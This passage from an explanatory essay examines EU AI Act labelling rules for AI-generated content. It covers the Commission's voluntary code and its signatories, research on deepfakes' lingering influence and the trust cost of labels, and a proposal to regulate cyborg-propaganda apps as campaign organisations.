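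In June the Commission published a voluntary code on how to comply. Signatories agree to combine signed metadata with another layer of marking, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, writes that Google has also been working with companies including Apple, Eleven Labs, NVIDIA and OpenAI on transparency for AI content. These companies provide many of the most popular tools, so marks should become common on ordinary AI content. But the number of signatories doesn't measure what share of the synthetic media in people's feeds carries a mark, and an operator like CopyCop, which runs its own modified models, can leave the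 marks out.

Even an accurate label doesn't fully remove a deepfake's influence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (*Communications Psychology*, January 2026) reports an experiment in which fake videos still influenced people who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake.

Labels can also reduce trust in honest users. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. This loss of trust occurs when readers think that some of the material is AI-made and some is not, as on most social media feeds. A candidate who labels a dubbed speech, as the law requires if it counts as a deepfake, may therefore lose some trust, while a covert operator who ignores the law avoids that loss.

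Kunst and colleagues argue that the AI Act is also a poor fit for cyborg propaganda because it relies on a distinction between people and bots, which these campaigns blur. They would instead regulate the companies that run the apps as political campaign organisations, which have to disclose who is directing the messages.
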